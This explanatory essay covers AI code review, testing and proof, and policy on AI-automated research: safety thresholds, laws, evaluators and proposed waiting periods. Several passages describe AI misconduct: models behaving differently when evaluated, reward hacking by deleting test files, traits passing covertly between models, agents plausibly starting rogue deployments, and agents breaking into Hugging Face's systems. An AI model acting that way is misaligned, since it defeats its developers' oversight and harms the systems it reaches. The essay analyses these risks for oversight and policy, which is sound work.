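At Anthropic, Claude checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the changes can merge. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, it found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

Those bugs had already got past the engineers and whatever checks existed at the time, so the third that Claude caught is in addition to what people caught. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, though, and a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. The company also says its engineers made these mistakes, so the test measures how well Claude reviews human work, while most of the code it now has to review comes from Claude.

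A second check is worth most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the faults, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both miss is

q² + r q(1 − q).

If two reviewers each miss two thirds of the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 56% of the faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 44%. If they always miss the same faults, they catch 33%, the same as one reviewer alone.

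An author and a reviewer can also share errors if they are copies of the same model. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain library function rejects dangerous input, it will write code that relies on this. A copy reviewing that code will probably miss the flaw because it learned the same thing. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers, as Sumner did in the Bun port, should keep a bad explanation from influencing them, but it can't supply information that both copies lack. A model from another company may make different mistakes, though companies train on much of the same public text.

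### What tests, human review and proof establish

A test runs a program on particular inputs. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from real use all give the right result, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. For n inputs, the limit is roughly 3/n. This limit doesn't apply to inputs unlike the ones drawn. If someone hides a line that unlocks the program for one eight-character password, random testing would almost certainly miss it, because there are about 218 trillion passwords of that length made of letters and digits.

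A reviewer reading the code might notice a strange line at once. Reviewers can also point out that the program solves the wrong problem, which tests won't reveal if the person who wrote them misunderstood the problem in the same way. But reviewers get tired, and no one can say afterwards what share of the faults they found.

A formal proof covers every possible input. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a checking program verifies each step of an argument that the code satisfies it. If the specification limits who may unlock the program, a hidden password that lets in anyone else makes the proof fail. But the specification itself can be flawed. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain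 the same items as the input.

The length of a proof matters little when a program checks it. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody could read the longer version, but people only need to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checker, which is much smaller than the proof.

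In AI development, proof is best suited to code such as kernels, where a slower existing version defines the correct output. No one knows how to write a specification for "this trained model gives honest answers", so developers have to test for honesty, and the model may recognise the test. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share sale prospectus that Claude might behave differently when it detects or infers that it is being evaluated.

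### Security flaws in code that works

Code can pass all its ordinary tests and still be unsafe, because attackers look for inputs that its author overlooked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) measured how often this happens, using 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests but secure code for 10.5%.

The researchers picked requests where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, so the 10.5% figure doesn't predict the rate on everyday work or show that people do better. The model also dates from May 2025, and current models may write much safer code. Still, the result shows that a high score for working code is weak evidence of security.

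Models have also become very good at finding such flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme to look for weaknesses in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cyber defence was then limited by how fast people could repair them. Anthropic has also been searching its own internal systems, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports over 18,000 problems found there. That figure doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, or AI-written code from human code. Attackers can also use models to find flaws, so defenders need to find and repair them first.

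### Faults that reach the next model

Fixing a bug in a calendar app makes the next release work properly, but fixing a bug in training code does not correct the model weights that the bug has already changed.

Suppose a company trains a model to repair programs, and the scorer gives full marks whenever the test file is missing. Some attempts happen to delete the file and earn full marks, so training makes deletion more likely. An engineer later repairs the scorer, but the model keeps deleting the file until someone trains it not to. If the model has meanwhile written practice examples for its successor, the successor may learn to delete the file too.

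One model can pass a habit to another through training examples that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. A company that builds several models from the same starting point still faces this risk, and reading the training data would not have revealed the problem in this experiment.

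A fault in evaluation code can hide a model's misbehavior. Suppose a safety test counts any run that crashes as a pass, and a model misbehaves in 4% of completed runs. If half the runs crash, the measured rate drops to 2%, even though the model hasn't improved. If the company then keeps whichever training method gives the lowest rate, it may choose one that causes more crashes.

Anthropic describes how people could lose control of AI if models build their own successors. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions, and this could become more frequent with each generation while people understand it less. Imperfect checks could still prevent this if they remove enough of the problem each time. Suppose a model is misaligned in one session in a thousand, and the rate doubles with each generation when there are no checks. After seven generations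 it would be about 13%. If checks remove 60% of the problem in each generation, the rate instead falls by 20% each time and the problem dies out. If they remove only 40%, the rate rises by 20% each time. Nobody has measured these growth rates for real models, and Anthropic concedes that developers may be unable to build tools that would show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers an outside study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without people knowing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training.

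### AI research thresholds

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name certain abilities and the precautions each one requires. Automated AI research is one of these abilities, but the companies set different thresholds for it.

Anthropic has raised its threshold for AI research automation. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the spring 2025 policy, under which Anthropic would add protections once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company or speed up model scaling too much. To meet the automation threshold in the current Responsible Scaling Policy, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

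The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects in one year the progress that would take two at the baseline rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress. This second route covers the danger of a large acceleration before full automation, which METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered.

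The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can sustain progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The framework calls for stronger security at High, and at Critical it calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

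Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also sets separate levels for speed and automation. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. The framework calls for tighter protection of the model's weights at both levels. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

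Anthropic's speed test requires a doubling and OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase, while Google uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would nearly meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and said that the public version understated the acceleration.

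METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner points out that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In a November comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. She said that, from her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

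On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model had not met the threshold but that this judgment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic and Cotra now both think the threshold is met, but Cotra relied on METR's findings, while Anthropic relied on a forecast that outsiders can't examine. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

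People can accept all of METR's published figures and still disagree, largely because of the baseline. METR's chart shows a rise of about 29 points a year, up from 15 before October 2025. But the policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, or roughly 11 of the 14 extra points. That implies a pace of about 18 points a year without AI, and the current pace is only 1.6 times that. At the top of METR's confidence interval, where the current pace is 2.8 times the old one, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2.1.

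Crossing the line doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this stage to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by employees and models, among other measures. It also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned, and wants its internal attempts to break its safeguards to find more weaknesses than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes. The policy lists more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. thezvi observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so the arrangement ultimately depends on trusting the company.

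### What the law requires now

The most relevant law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers that break these rules or their own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

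Each company writes its own framework, so the law is only as strict as that framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and development on a model before the developer puts the model on the market.

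None of these laws stops a company from having a model work on its successor. None requires the company to get an official's approval, delay the work, or publish how much AI has sped up its research.

### Reporting and outside evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists automated research among the risks he wanted the tests to cover, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, and asks Congress to add regular risk reports and independent evaluation. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require a report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within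 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and penalize false statements.

Regular reports would be more useful if they included signs of self-improvement, such as how much research AI agents complete and how much computing power they use. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after a delay. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research in January. The first models to benefit might finish training in June, and it could take two or three more models to show that the trend had changed. By then, research would have been moving faster for most of a year. In its prospectus, Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened.

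OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how their pretraining improves and use these figures to judge the industry's pace, though the figures don't include gains from later stages of training. Companies that can choose their own measures can pick flattering ones, which is a good argument for a common list.

Outside evaluators could check what the companies report. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico. They can look at raw data and question the people who produced it. But a company that picks its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Anthropic's framework would therefore have evaluators rated and assigned, and would bar financial ties to the companies they assess. METR already comes close to this standard because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although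 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

The Korea Times article suggests borrowing a rule from company accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American public companies must assess their own financial controls, and at many companies an independent auditor must verify them. A similar rule could require audits of the controls on AI agents. But the methods for judging an agent's behaviour are still new, unlike the long-established standards for checking accounts.

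Because of trade secrets, evaluators may learn far more than they can publish. METR's October assessment, for example, has most of its strongest evidence redacted. A government agency could read the full version and keep it confidential, and thezvi relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it. Confidential review would address the worry about competitors, but the public would then have to trust the agency as well as the evaluator.

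### A waiting period between generations

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of AI progress generally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* explains that the risk assessments would come before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, which goes well beyond current law.

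The speed limit is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The wait slows development more when generations are short. If a generation takes 180 days, a 60-day wait lengthens it to 240 and lowers the pace by a quarter. If AI has cut a generation to 10 days, the same wait lengthens it to 70 and lowers the pace from 36 generations a year to about 5. Ord's version of runaway growth also requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, which the wait prevents.

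Anthropic now applies a 14-day version to itself. If each generation took 10 days to develop, this would still allow about 15 generations a year. The company exempts safety research, and the older model can continue all kinds of research while the new one waits. A law would also have to define which models count. Otherwise a company could release a series of small updates, none of which officially advances the frontier.

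Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company also delayed internal use of one advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards. These steps take time and money, so they are more convincing than a statement of intent, but Anthropic can reverse any of them on its own.

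### Making a slowdown verifiable

Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A credible agreement would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Checking compliance would be harder than with missiles. As Anthropic points out, training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many legitimate uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary inspection methods and trust.

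A waiting period before new models can be used for research is hard to check from outside. An inspector can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether its agents are doing research or answering customers, because both run on the same chips. An embedded evaluator could check the records of which model did which job, provided the company gave the evaluator access and kept honest records. For now, this makes a waiting period easier to check at a cooperative company than in a country that refuses inspections.

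### The case against pacing

Losing a lead worries even people who want to go slower. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If American companies had a six-month lead and waited 90 days in every generation, they could lose that lead in two generations. This assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down and don't depend on American progress, and both assumptions are uncertain. Domestic rivals have not stopped either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

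Amodei says good practice can spread through competition, though he also wants a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the measure. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures, and what happens with measures that help a company hire may not happen with measures that delay its next product.

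OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei after he first called for a slowdown in September, but The Indian Express reports that US president Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use and would lose business if they trained less, which is a reason to examine Huang's argument closely but doesn't make it wrong. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A Congress with a Democratic majority may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

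Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Publishing risk reports and assigning evaluators independently would limit both dangers, but whoever had the power to block a model could still misuse it.

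Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override important parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has said publicly that federal law should replace state law only if it is at least as strict. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei opposes stopping development entirely because he thinks it would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would give up great benefits. Enforcing a ban would also require solving the same verification problem as enforcing a pause, and the solution would have to work indefinitely.
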